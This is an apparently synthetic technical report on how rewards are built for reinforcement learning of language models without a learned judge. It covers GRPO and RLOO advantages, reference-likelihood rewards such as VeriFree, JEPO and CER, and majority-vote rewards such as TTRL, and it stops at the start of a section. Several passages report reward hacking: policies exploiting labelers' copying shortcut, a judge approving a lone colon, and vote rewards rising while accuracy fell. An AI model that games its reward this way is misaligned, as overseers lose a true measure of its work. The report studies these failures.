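# Rewards for reinforcement learning of language models without a learned judge

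## How a reward steers fine-tuning, and where it can come from

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then adjust it in further stages, one of which is reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a set of prompts, some procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the parameters so that responses with high rewards become more probable.

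The source of that number has changed over time. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a separate reward model on human comparisons between texts, then fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to score well on it. ChatGPT later popularized this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In late 2024 a second method spread in mathematics and code, in which a short program checks the final answer against a known one or runs the generated code against tests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 as the first models to use it successfully. Newer methods try to avoid needing a reward model, an answer key, or both, by computing the reward from the language model's own probabilities or from agreement among its responses. Researchers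 disagree about how far such rewards can replace the older ones.

In this report, the *policy* is the language model being trained. A *rollout* is one response sampled from it, usually some reasoning followed by an answer. A *reference answer* comes with the training data, and trainers assume it is correct. A *gold reward* is 1 if the rollout's final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A *learned judge* is any model, trained or prompted, whose output serves as the reward.

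### The training loop

A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample a group of rollouts for each from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt.
2. Score every rollout.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
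4. Change the parameters so that every token in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
5. Sample fresh rollouts from the updated policy and start again.

The advantage of rollout *i* is A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r), and each of its tokens contributes A_i × ∇ log π(token | everything before it) to the update. The gradient term gives the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely, and the advantage sets the sign and size of the step. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so if the final answer is correct, a mistake in the reasoning gets the same credit as the good reasoning around it.

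Lambert uses a prompt about the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. If four rollouts end in 77, 75, 75 and 58, the mean gold reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Final answer | Gold reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| 75 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| 75 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
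| 58 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The last column shows REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an estimator that Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019 and that *Back to Basics* (2024) applies to language models. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others. The correct rollout gets 1 − 0, and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3. Leaving a rollout out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Lambert shows that the RLOO advantages equal the mean-subtracted rewards multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size, which is a factor of 4/3 here.

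Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because the divisor changes from prompt to prompt. If one rollout in 64 is correct, its GRPO advantage is about 7.9; if half are correct, each correct one gets 1. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division to remove the bias. Lambert notes that this puts less weight on the hard prompts where one rare success may carry the most useful signal.

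Now suppose nobody had supplied the correct answer, 77. A *consensus reward*, in its simplest form, gives 1 to rollouts that agree with the group's most common answer. Here that answer is 75, so the two rollouts that gave it get a GRPO advantage of +1, while the correct one gets −1. The arithmetic from step 3 onward is the same, but the update now pushes the policy toward a wrong answer.

Only the differences between rewards within a group of rollouts affect the update. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and a group whose rewards are all equal produces no update. Gold rewards are all equal when the rollouts for a prompt are all right or all wrong, so many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time, according to Lambert. A reward that measures the policy's confidence still changes the policy on prompts where every rollout is wrong, because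 two rollouts rarely have identical confidence.

### The KL penalty, and the contrast with supervised fine-tuning

A policy that trains long enough against an imperfect reward can drift into writing text that scores well but reads badly. Many recipes therefore add a penalty for distance from the starting model. It is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Trainers keep a frozen copy of the starting model and compare the probabilities that it and the policy give to each rollout the policy produces. The penalty grows when the policy's probability is much higher than the starting model's, so it is largest for habits the starting model would almost never have shown.

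Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores were still valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the writing coherent and on topic. In a test with an artificial reward for positive sentiment, they found that policies allowed to drift further earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

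The penalty is common, but Lambert lists several reasoning models whose developers dropped it, arguing that gold rewards are harder to over-optimize and that the policy needs room to explore. That argument may not apply to a reward that depends on the policy's own outputs. With or without the penalty, GRPO clips each update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the objective.

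Supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage before reinforcement learning, also raises the probability of tokens, but they come from a text that somebody else wrote, which the model learns to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the text itself and learns only how good the whole text was, including when it was bad. This difference can greatly affect what a model retains. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate city streets with absolute directions (north, east) and were then tested with relative ones (left, right). Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. This is an extreme case, with a change of vocabulary designed to expose memorization, but in all their task variants Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised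 accuracy on the changed task and supervised fine-tuning lowered it.

Supervised fine-tuning can use a reference answer as text to imitate, while reinforcement learning can use it to evaluate reasoning that the policy produced on its own.

### Why gold rewards and learned judges are not enough

Gold rewards suit tasks with a short answer that a simple rule can check. But much of what people ask of language models, such as an essay, a medical explanation or a piece of advice, can have many good versions, and no string comparison will recognize them all. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that every new task also needs its own answer, test or other criterion, even if the scoring is then automatic, and that these are expensive in expert fields. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) add in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*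 that reliable answers become harder to get as models approach or pass human expertise in a field.

Learned judges cover more tasks, but they bring problems that were already visible in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human comparisons for their summarization models. When choosing among four texts, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, and with the hired labelers 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task (guessing would give 25%). The finished models mostly copied whole sentences from the source article, and labelers preferred the results even to human-written summaries. The researchers attributed this partly to some labelers checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, a shortcut that the policy had learned to exploit.

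A judge is also a second model to run. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter model, the same size as the policy, and scored all 64 rollouts for every question. Prompted judges need no comparison data, but they have exploitable errors of their own. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, cites a case in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

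### What each reward needs

Besides plain gold rewards, three kinds of reward avoid the learned judge. A *reference-likelihood reward* is computed from the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. A consensus reward measures agreement with the policy's other rollouts on the same prompt. A *confidence reward* measures how certain the policy is of its own output, without using a reference answer or a vote. Consensus and confidence rewards are both *intrinsic rewards* because they use only the policy's own outputs.

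| Reward | Training data | Second model | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Prompts only | None | Confidence must go along with correctness |
| Consensus | Prompts only | None | Needs answers that can be compared, and several rollouts per prompt |
| Gold | Prompts with reference answers | None | Needs answers that a rule can check |
| Reference-likelihood | Prompts with reference answers | None | One reference answer may cover only some of the good responses |
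| Learned judge | Prompts, often with reference answers or rubrics; human preferences if the judge is a trained reward model | Yes | Cost, bias, exploitable errors |

Unit tests for code are grouped with gold rewards here because they serve as the reference answer, and someone has to supply them for each problem. Proof checkers and games also give rewards without a judge, but only for tasks that come with a formal system or a set of rules.

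Reference-likelihood rewards need a reference answer for every prompt, which the literature's labels can obscure. Gupta and Joshi accurately call them "verifier-free", since no program or model checks the answer, but discuss them under the heading "Rewards without a trusted reference". Yang and colleagues order methods by decreasing supervision and put these rewards at the same level as confidence and consensus, while conceding that a separate answer for every task "remains close to per-instance supervision". The concession seems more accurate than the grouping, since only consensus and confidence rewards are fully unsupervised. The advantage of reference-likelihood rewards is that they need no judge even when the reference answer is a phrase or a paragraph that no matching rule could handle.

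Consensus rewards need little data, but they suit a limited range of tasks. As He and colleagues point out, voting works well in mathematics, where answers have a clear format, but many general tasks offer no suitable way to decide whether two responses agree.

### Terms and metrics for judging the results

A test is *in-domain* if it uses the kind of task the policy trained on and *out-of-domain* otherwise. Papers differ on what counts as the same kind of task. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions related to two English sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and treated every other benchmark as out-of-domain. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese set. CMATH is out-of-domain only in a weak sense, because it also tests mathematics.

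*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. The copied summaries are a mild example. *Collapse* is a lasting fall in true accuracy during training. The two often occur together. With a majority-vote reward, He and colleagues saw the reward keep climbing while accuracy on held-out problems fell. But hacking can leave accuracy flat, and someone who watches only the training reward will notice neither hacking nor collapse.

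Three metrics describe accuracy over *k* rollouts per test problem. *avg@k* is the share of the rollouts that are correct. *maj@k* is 1 if the most common answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and *pass@k* is 1 if at least one rollout is correct and 0 otherwise. Each is then averaged over the test problems. For the four rollouts on the sum of primes, avg@4 is 25%, maj@4 is 0 and pass@4 is 1.

avg@k estimates the same quantity as the accuracy of a single rollout (pass@1), with less noise. This matters on small tests such as AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems on which one lucky answer is worth more than three points. He and colleagues use 32 rollouts per problem there.

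pass@k is more a measure of what the policy can reach at all. If each rollout solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a policy that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@32 of about 81%. Training can raise avg@k while pass@k stays flat or falls. That pattern suggests *sharpening*, in which the policy concentrates its probability on answers it already preferred and gives up others that were sometimes right. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report pass@k alongside pass@1, since the single-rollout figure alone would show such a run as plain improvement.

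## Rewards from the probability of a reference answer

A reference-likelihood reward does not depend on the answer the policy wrote, so it needs no rule for checking whether that answer matches the reference.

For one rollout, the computation has four steps:

1. Sample a rollout and find the point where the reasoning ends and the final answer begins.
2. Remove the policy's answer and put the reference answer in its place.
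3. Run the model once over the whole text: the prompt, the reasoning and the reference answer.
4. Read off the probability of each token in the reference answer and combine these into one number.

Step 3 takes little compute because a single pass over existing text gives the probabilities of all its tokens, whereas writing text takes one pass per token. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that the policy doesn't need to write an answer, so sampling can stop where the reasoning ends.

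Step 2 can go wrong at the tag that marks the policy's answer, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The tag's closing bracket can merge with the characters after it into a single token, so the same visible text can split into different tokens before and after the swap. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the text just before the bracket, where no token in the vocabulary spans the cut. Training became unstable when they cut after the full tag instead.

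### Turning token probabilities into one number

The methods differ mainly in step 4. Let p_1 to p_n be the probabilities of the n tokens in the reference answer, each conditional on the prompt, the reasoning and the reference tokens before it. Zhou and colleagues' method, VeriFree, multiplies them, which gives the probability of writing the reference answer exactly. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes their mean. Kwiatkowski and colleagues study the logarithm of the product, both as a sum and as an average per token. *NOVER* (2025) starts from perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

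The table compares them on a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and on a 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.7. Logarithms are natural.

| Quantity | Formula | Three tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | p_1 × … × p_n | 0.36 | 10⁻³¹ |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p_1 + … + p_n) / n | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Log-probability | log p_1 + … + log p_n | −1.02 | −71.3 |
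| Log-probability per token | log-probability / n | −0.34 | −0.36 |
| Perplexity (basis of NOVER) | exp(−log-probability per token) | 1.41 | 1.43 |

All five are usable on the short answer. The product is almost zero on the long one, even though the model predicts each token fairly well. Suppose a second rollout contains better reasoning that raises every token's probability from 0.70 to 0.72. The whole answer becomes about 280 times as probable, but the product is still only about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, and the difference between the two rewards is far too small to move the parameters. The log-probability rises from −71.3 to −65.7, which is a clear signal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify the tiny difference between the products, but implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, and that constant would be so much larger than the standard deviation that the result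 would stay close to zero.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues expected this failure on long free-form answers, and in their experiments, models trained with the probability reward failed to learn from mathematical proofs. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on reference answers of fewer than seven tokens.

Yu and colleagues object to multiplying token probabilities even for short answers, because one improbable token can dominate the product. In their example, token probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) give products that differ by a factor of five, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. A low probability on the first token often means only that the policy would have begun with a different word. Given the reference's first word, the policy predicts the rest well, and the mean reflects those later probabilities.

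The mean also has a weakness, because the improbable token is sometimes the one that matters. Take a ten-token answer in which nine tokens are routine, with probability 0.95 each, and the other determines whether the answer is correct. If reasoning raises that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.006 to 0.57, but the mean rises only from 0.86 to 0.95. Small shifts in the routine tokens' probabilities could offset that increase in the mean. The mean is also not the probability of any event, so it lacks the product's link to exact-match reward.

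Averaging the log-probability per token makes little difference with GRPO. All rollouts for a prompt share one reference answer, so averaging divides every reward in the group by the same token count n, and GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so averaging reduces the weight of prompts with long answers.

### What RLPR and NOVER add

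Some reference answers are easy to predict from the question alone. RLPR therefore computes a base score, the mean token probability of the reference answer without any reasoning before it, and subtracts this from the reward. It then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues say this removes the influence of the question and the answer, and their policy did worse without it. But the base score is the same for every rollout on a prompt, so it cancels out of advantages that compare rollouts within a group. With such advantages, the benefit would have to come from the clipping, which sets the reward to zero whenever the reasoning made the reference answer less probable than it was without reasoning. *NOVER* drops a similar baseline as redundant under GRPO.

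RLPR also filters prompts by difficulty, but its continuous reward has no obvious cutoff between solved and unsolved. Yu and colleagues therefore discard prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation across rollouts. They update the threshold using a moving average of recent standard deviations, because a fixed threshold would become too strict or too loose as the rewards change during training.

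NOVER divides the exponent in perplexity by 1 + log(number of reasoning tokens) to correct what the paper calls perplexity's length bias. At equal answer probability, this favors longer reasoning. With a log-probability of −0.36 per answer token, the score is 1.07 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.05 after 1,000, where lower is better. A separate efficiency reward favors shorter reasoning. It equals the share of the other rollouts that are both longer and worse. Both rewards count only if the rollout follows the required format.

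Perplexity gains varied so widely between samples that they destabilized training, so NOVER uses only each rollout's rank within its group. For tasks with an objectively correct answer, the best rollout gets 1 and the others get 0. For open-ended tasks, a group of eight rollouts gets 1, 7/8 and so on down to 1/8, in order of rank. Ranking solves the problem of scale but discards the size of the differences, so the best of eight nearly useless rollouts still gets a reward of 1.

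NOVER's scorer is a lagging copy of the policy. Every 100 steps, the copy moves a tenth of the way toward the current policy, which keeps the scores stable but lets them reflect what the policy has learned.

### Why the product equals exact-match reward on average

VeriFree's product has a property that the mean and the logarithm lack. Write x for the prompt, z for the reasoning, a for the reference answer and b for the answer that the policy would write. An exact-match reward is 1 if b = a and 0 otherwise. For fixed reasoning, its expected value is a sum over all possible answers:

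Σ_b π(b | x, z) × 1[b = a] = π(a | x, z)

Only the term with b = a remains, and it is VeriFree's reward. Averaging both sides over the reasoning shows that the two rewards have the same expected value, so training on either one optimizes the same objective.

They differ in noise. The exact-match reward depends on two random draws, the reasoning and then the answer. VeriFree replaces the second draw with its average, a technique that statisticians call Rao-Blackwellization. By the law of total variance,

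Var(exact match) = E_z[variance from drawing the answer] + Var(VeriFree)

and the first term on the right cannot be negative. Zhou and colleagues prove the same inequality for the gradient estimates, where noise slows learning. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, prove it with leave-one-out baselines included.

Suppose two rollouts contain reasoning that leads to the reference answer with probabilities 0.36 and 0.30. VeriFree always ranks the first one higher. With exact match, the rewards tie 56% of the time, which gives no information about which reasoning was better. The first rollout gets the higher reward 25% of the time, and the second wrongly gets it 19% of the time.

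The advantage shrinks when the reasoning already settles the answer. If a rollout's reasoning ends with "so the total is 77", the sampled answer will almost always be 77. The variance from sampling the answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.23 at p = 0.36 but 0.01 at p = 0.99. The gain is therefore probably largest on questions where the answer is still uncertain after the reasoning ends.

The equality also assumes that exactly one string is correct. When several are, VeriFree still equals exact match, but exact match gives no reward to correct answers that differ from the reference.

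### The second term in the gradient

A gold reward is a fixed number once the rollout exists. A reference-likelihood reward also depends on the policy's parameters, because the policy supplies the probabilities. This adds a term to the gradient. For the log-probability reward, the objective is

J = Σ_z π(z | x) log π(a | x, z)

The parameters appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two sums:

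∇J = Σ_z ∇π(z | x) × log π(a | x, z) + Σ_z π(z | x) × ∇log π(a | x, z)

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, both are averages over sampled reasoning:

∇J = E_z[ log π(a | x, z) × ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a | x, z) ]

The left-hand term is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes reasoning more probable in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce the gradient's noise without adding bias, because the probabilities of all reasoning sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. The right-hand term is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to write the reference answer after the reasoning it has just produced. With no reasoning, the left-hand term disappears and the method reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the answer.

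VeriFree has the same two terms, but its supervised term is weighted by π(a | x, z), because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. RLPR treats the reward as a constant, so it omits the supervised term. It applies the reward to the whole rollout, including the policy's own answer, which is not used to compute the reward.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a constant weight of 1 could teach bad reasoning. Suppose the reasoning concludes that 7 apples remain, but the reference answer is 6. The log-probability gradient still trains the policy to write 6 after that reasoning, which weakens the connection between reasoning and answer. VeriFree weights this gradient by the probability of 6 given the reasoning, which is low, so the effect is negligible. They offer this as a hypothesis for why earlier log-probability methods did worse, but did not test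 it separately.

Tang and colleagues multiply the supervised term by a coefficient. The best values were between 0 and 0.01 for short mathematical answers and about 1 for longer answers and proofs, which fits the hypothesis fairly well. VeriFree's weighting doesn't help on long answers, because a weight of 10⁻³¹ makes the term negligible whether the reasoning is good or bad.

### Logarithm of the mean: JEPO

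The logarithm changes which rollouts matter most. The table compares four rollouts, after which the reference answer has probability 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. It gives each rollout's advantage over the other three under the probability reward, the log-probability reward and JEPO, Tang and colleagues' method.

| Probability of reference answer | Probability reward | Log-probability reward | JEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
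| 0.9 | +0.70 | +3.20 | +0.63 |
| 0.5 | +0.17 | +2.41 | +0.12 |
| 0.1 | −0.37 | +0.27 | −0.22 |
| 0.001 | −0.50 | −5.87 | −0.29 |

With the log-probability reward, the worst rollout dominates the update, and the rollout at 0.1 gets a small positive advantage only because it is much better than the worst one. This can be useful. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observe that a policy trained on probabilities gains almost nothing by moving the correct answer from 0 to 0.01, whereas the log-probability reward penalizes confident errors heavily and so keeps some probability on all plausible answers. But the most effective way to raise the average reward is then to avoid very bad rollouts, which is not quite the same as getting more answers right.

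JEPO stands for Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization. Tang and colleagues start from the quantity they would like to maximize, the log-probability of reaching the reference answer through any reasoning, log E_z[π(a | x, z)]. Samples give no unbiased estimate of its gradient. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the log-probability objective is a lower bound on the target, and often a loose one. For the four rollouts above, the mean of the logs is −2.50 and the log of the mean is −0.98. JEPO therefore takes the mean over the group first:

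R = log[ (1/G) × Σ_i π(a | x, z_i) ]

All G rollouts share this value. To find one rollout's advantage, JEPO subtracts from it the same quantity computed without that rollout. The bound tightens as G grows and converges to the target.

In the table, JEPO's advantages have the same signs and order as those from the probability reward. However, JEPO's advantages do not vanish on long answers, because they would stay the same if all four probabilities were multiplied by 10⁻³⁰. In a group of four, a rollout's advantage cannot fall below −log(4/3), about −0.29, but it has no upper limit, so on long answers the best rollout can receive nearly all the credit.

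Taking the logarithm last also changes the supervised term. In its gradient, each rollout is weighted by its share of the group's total probability, which is 60% for the best rollout here and 0.07% for the worst. This answers most of the objection about the apples when some rollout in the group contains good reasoning. If all the rollouts are bad, the weights still sum to 1, so the policy learns to write the reference answer anyway.

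Length normalization does no harm with the plain log-probability under GRPO, but it does with JEPO. Dividing by n inside the mean changes how strongly the best rollout dominates, and Tang and colleagues report that JEPO then works poorly on proofs. They divide the advantages by their standard deviation, clip them to between −1 and 1, and add a penalty of 10 for rollouts that don't follow the answer format.

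### Correct answers in other words

All of these rewards measure the probability of one string, even when the correct answer can be written in other ways. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5, which is equal to 1.6. After a rollout that reasons in decimals, the policy would write 1.6 with probability 0.90, 8/5 with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer otherwise. After a rollout that reasons in fractions, it would write 8/5 half the time and a wrong answer half the time. The decimal reasoning leads to a correct answer 95% of the time and the fractional reasoning 50%, but VeriFree gives them rewards of 0.05 and 0.50. The update then favors the less reliable reasoning because its notation matches the reference.

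The problem is milder when the wording of an answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. If the policy always writes a third of its correct answers in the reference's form, every reward in the group shrinks by the same factor. Under the log-probability reward, that factor becomes an additive constant and cancels in the advantages. The supervised term also gradually teaches the policy the reference's style. Harm comes mainly from cases like the one above, where a rollout's approach also determines how it phrases the result. Such cases are presumably more common in open-ended answers than in mathematics.

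One remedy is to sum the probabilities of all correct versions of the answer. Tang and colleagues conclude that listing every equivalent answer is impractical, if it is possible at all. They concede that ordinary reinforcement learning has the advantage where a good matching rule exists. Zhou and colleagues tried a limited version of the remedy in mathematics. They sampled answers from a stronger trained model, kept those that a checking program accepted as equivalent, and added them to the training data. Results improved slightly, which suggests that the problem is small for short mathematical answers but is weak evidence about longer ones.

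Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, propose a different remedy. Their reward, CER, scores the answer that the policy actually wrote, by asking how probable the reference answer is after the kind of reasoning that leads to the written answer. The estimate reuses the group's own rollouts. For a written answer b and M samples of reasoning z_j,

CER(b) = Σ_j π(b | x, z_j) π(a | x, z_j) / Σ_j π(b | x, z_j)

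This is a weighted average of the reference answer's probability, in which reasoning counts for more if it makes b likely. Xiao and colleagues use the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". Suppose the policy has produced three pieces of reasoning, with these probabilities for each answer:

| Written answer | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 | Reasoning 3 | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
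| No | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Quantum physics is not deterministic | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The long answer gets as much credit as the reference itself because the same reasoning leads to both, and no rule or judge is needed to check that they mean the same thing.

But CER can reward a wrong answer when the policy's reasoning tends to make both it and the right answer probable. On a counting problem whose answer is 14, Xiao and colleagues report rewards of 0.752 for 14, 0.313 for 13 and 0.00004 for 94. They attribute the reward for 13 to its closeness to 14. More likely, the policy was unsure between the two, so reasoning that made one probable also made the other probable. Partial credit for a close answer may help learning, but 13 is wrong and receives over 40% of the reward for the correct answer.

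Xiao and colleagues also prove that CER has the same expected value as the exact-match reward. Averaging over the answers the policy might write turns the weights on the reasoning back into the policy's own distribution, which gives E_z[π(a | x, z)] again. CER therefore spreads the same total credit over more answers, without raising the total for a policy that words correct answers differently from the reference. Because the equality holds for all parameter values, the full gradients must also be equal. CER trains differently in practice only because the implementation treats the reward as a constant and leaves out the gradient through it. The theorem is thus weaker support for CER than it first appears, since the update that helps with paraphrases is not the gradient of the theorem's objective.

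CER needs more scoring than the other rewards. With 16 rollouts, it computes the probability of 17 answers (the 16 sampled answers and the reference) after each of the 16 pieces of reasoning. This takes 272 passes, compared with 16 for VeriFree. Identical answers need scoring only once, and a smaller M makes scoring faster but less accurate.

### Any text as the reference answer

The reference can be any passage that follows another, not only an answer to a question, so the reward can also be computed on unlabeled text.

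Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used novels. They collected 30 books from 2024 or later, of which 22 supplied about 1,000 training chapters. The policy reads a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one, then reasons and writes a detailed plan. The reward, VR-CLI, measures how much the plan helps a frozen copy of the starting model to predict the real next chapter:

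improvement = 100 × [1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it]

An improvement below 0.05% earns 0, one from 0.05% to 1% earns 0.5, one from 1% to 2% earns 0.9, and anything higher earns 1. The thresholds are low because a plan changes the predictability of a whole chapter very little. Before training, the average plan made prediction 0.06% worse. Because the scorer is frozen, the reward has no supervised term, and the policy can raise it only by writing more helpful plans, not by making the scorer memorize chapters.

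The method assumes that a plan which makes the real chapter more predictable also leads to better writing. Gurung and Lapata's human readers did prefer the resulting chapters. However, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) found that training on this objective produces very repetitive reasoning. To fix this, it subtracts from the reward a weighted version of the plan's improvement in predicting a random chapter from a different book, so a plan that would help to predict any novel receives little reward. This change made the reasoning more diverse.

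Other work applies the idea to pretraining text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons before predicting the next token and earns a reward if the prediction is correct. This is a gold reward, with the text itself supplying the reference answer. *RLP* (2025) instead uses the log-probability of the true next token after a short piece of reasoning, minus its log-probability without reasoning under a slowly updated copy of the model. This gives a graded signal at every position. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) extends the target from a token to the next segment of text. None of the three needs people to write reference answers, which are the main data requirement of the other methods here.

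### Credit for individual tokens

A reference answer can also help to divide the credit within a rollout, which GRPO spreads evenly over all tokens. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, start from the log-probability reward and then adjust each token's share. They score the policy's reasoning a second time with a prompt that already contains the reference answer. For each token they take

log π(token | prompt with answer) − log π_start(token | prompt)

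where π_start is the frozen starting model. The idea is that a token which becomes more probable once the answer is known probably belongs to reasoning that leads there.

These differences are noisy and could make training unstable, so Piao and Park limit them. They normalize the differences to a mean of zero within each rollout, clip outliers and rescale the result to a weight w between −1 and 1. A token's final advantage is A + λ|A|w, where A is the rollout's advantage and λ is less than 1, so the adjustment never changes the advantage's sign. With A = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, tokens get between 0.6 and 1.8. With these limits, the method did better on average than the log-probability reward alone.

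However, the token signal compares the current policy with the frozen starting model, so a token can score well either because the answer makes it more likely or because earlier training already did. Using the current policy for both sides of the comparison would separate these effects. Conditioning on the answer may also favor tokens that anticipate it over tokens that help derive it.

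## Rewards from agreement between samples and from the model's confidence

Consensus and confidence rewards replace the reference answer with signals from the policy's own outputs.

### How TTRL turns a vote into a reward

The simplest consensus reward is a vote on the final answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their version test-time reinforcement learning because they train on the test questions themselves, without the answers. For each question, the algorithm runs as follows:

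1. Sample 64 rollouts from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer from each one.
3. Count the answers. The most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that stands in for the missing reference.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every rollout whose answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 to the rest.
5. Keep 32 of the 64 rollouts and update the policy on them with GRPO.

If a_i is the answer from rollout *i*, the pseudo-label and reward are

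a* = argmax_a Σ_i 1[a_i = a]  and  r_i = 1[a_i = a*]

Voting with all 64 rollouts makes the label more reliable, and training on half of them saves computation. Each pass through the questions repeats the vote with rollouts from the current policy, so a pseudo-label can change during training. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024.

Most papers call this a majority vote, but the winning answer only has to appear in more rollouts than any other. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that the correct term is plurality. In the TTRL pseudo-code, a tie goes to whichever tied answer came first.

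*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can go wrong. The policy's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may favor a different answer. Suppose the policy gives answer A 50% of the time, B 37.5% and C 12.5%. A wins a vote among eight rollouts about 63% of the time and a vote among 64 about 86% of the time. More rollouts reduce the sampling error, but if A is wrong, they also make the vote more likely to choose a wrong answer.

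### Hard and soft votes on eight rollouts

Suppose eight rollouts split 4, 3 and 1 among these answers. A soft vote gives each rollout a reward equal to its answer's share of the group, instead of 1 or 0. The last column shows the gold reward if B were correct.

| Answer | Rollouts | Hard reward | Hard advantage | Soft reward | Soft advantage | Gold advantage if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
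| A | 4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.500 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| B | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.375 | −0.26 | +1.29 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −2.32 | −0.77 |

If A is correct, the hard vote gives exactly the gold rewards. If B is correct, seven of the eight hard rewards are wrong, and only the rollout that answered C gets the right one. The soft vote still raises A and lowers B, but it lowers B only about a quarter as much as the hard vote does and puts most of the penalty on C.

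A soft vote can sometimes make a correct answer more probable when it is only the second most common. The group's mean soft reward is the sum of the squared shares, so an answer gets a positive advantage when its share exceeds that sum. Here the sum is 0.41, just above B's share of 0.375. If 16 rollouts split into 5, 4 and seven answers that occur once each, the sum is only 0.19. The second most common answer has a share of 0.25, so the update makes it more probable, whereas a hard vote would give it a reward of 0.

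The two votes also differ when no two of the eight answers agree. The soft rewards are then equal, so the policy does not change. The hard vote arbitrarily picks one of the eight and gives it an advantage of +2.65.

A wrong hard vote does less harm when the wrong answers are scattered than when they agree. Zuo and colleagues observe that a wrong pseudo-label still gives the correct reward of 0 to every wrong answer that differs from it, which they call a "lucky hit". On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, so a wrong vote reverses every reward.

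### Voting on meaning

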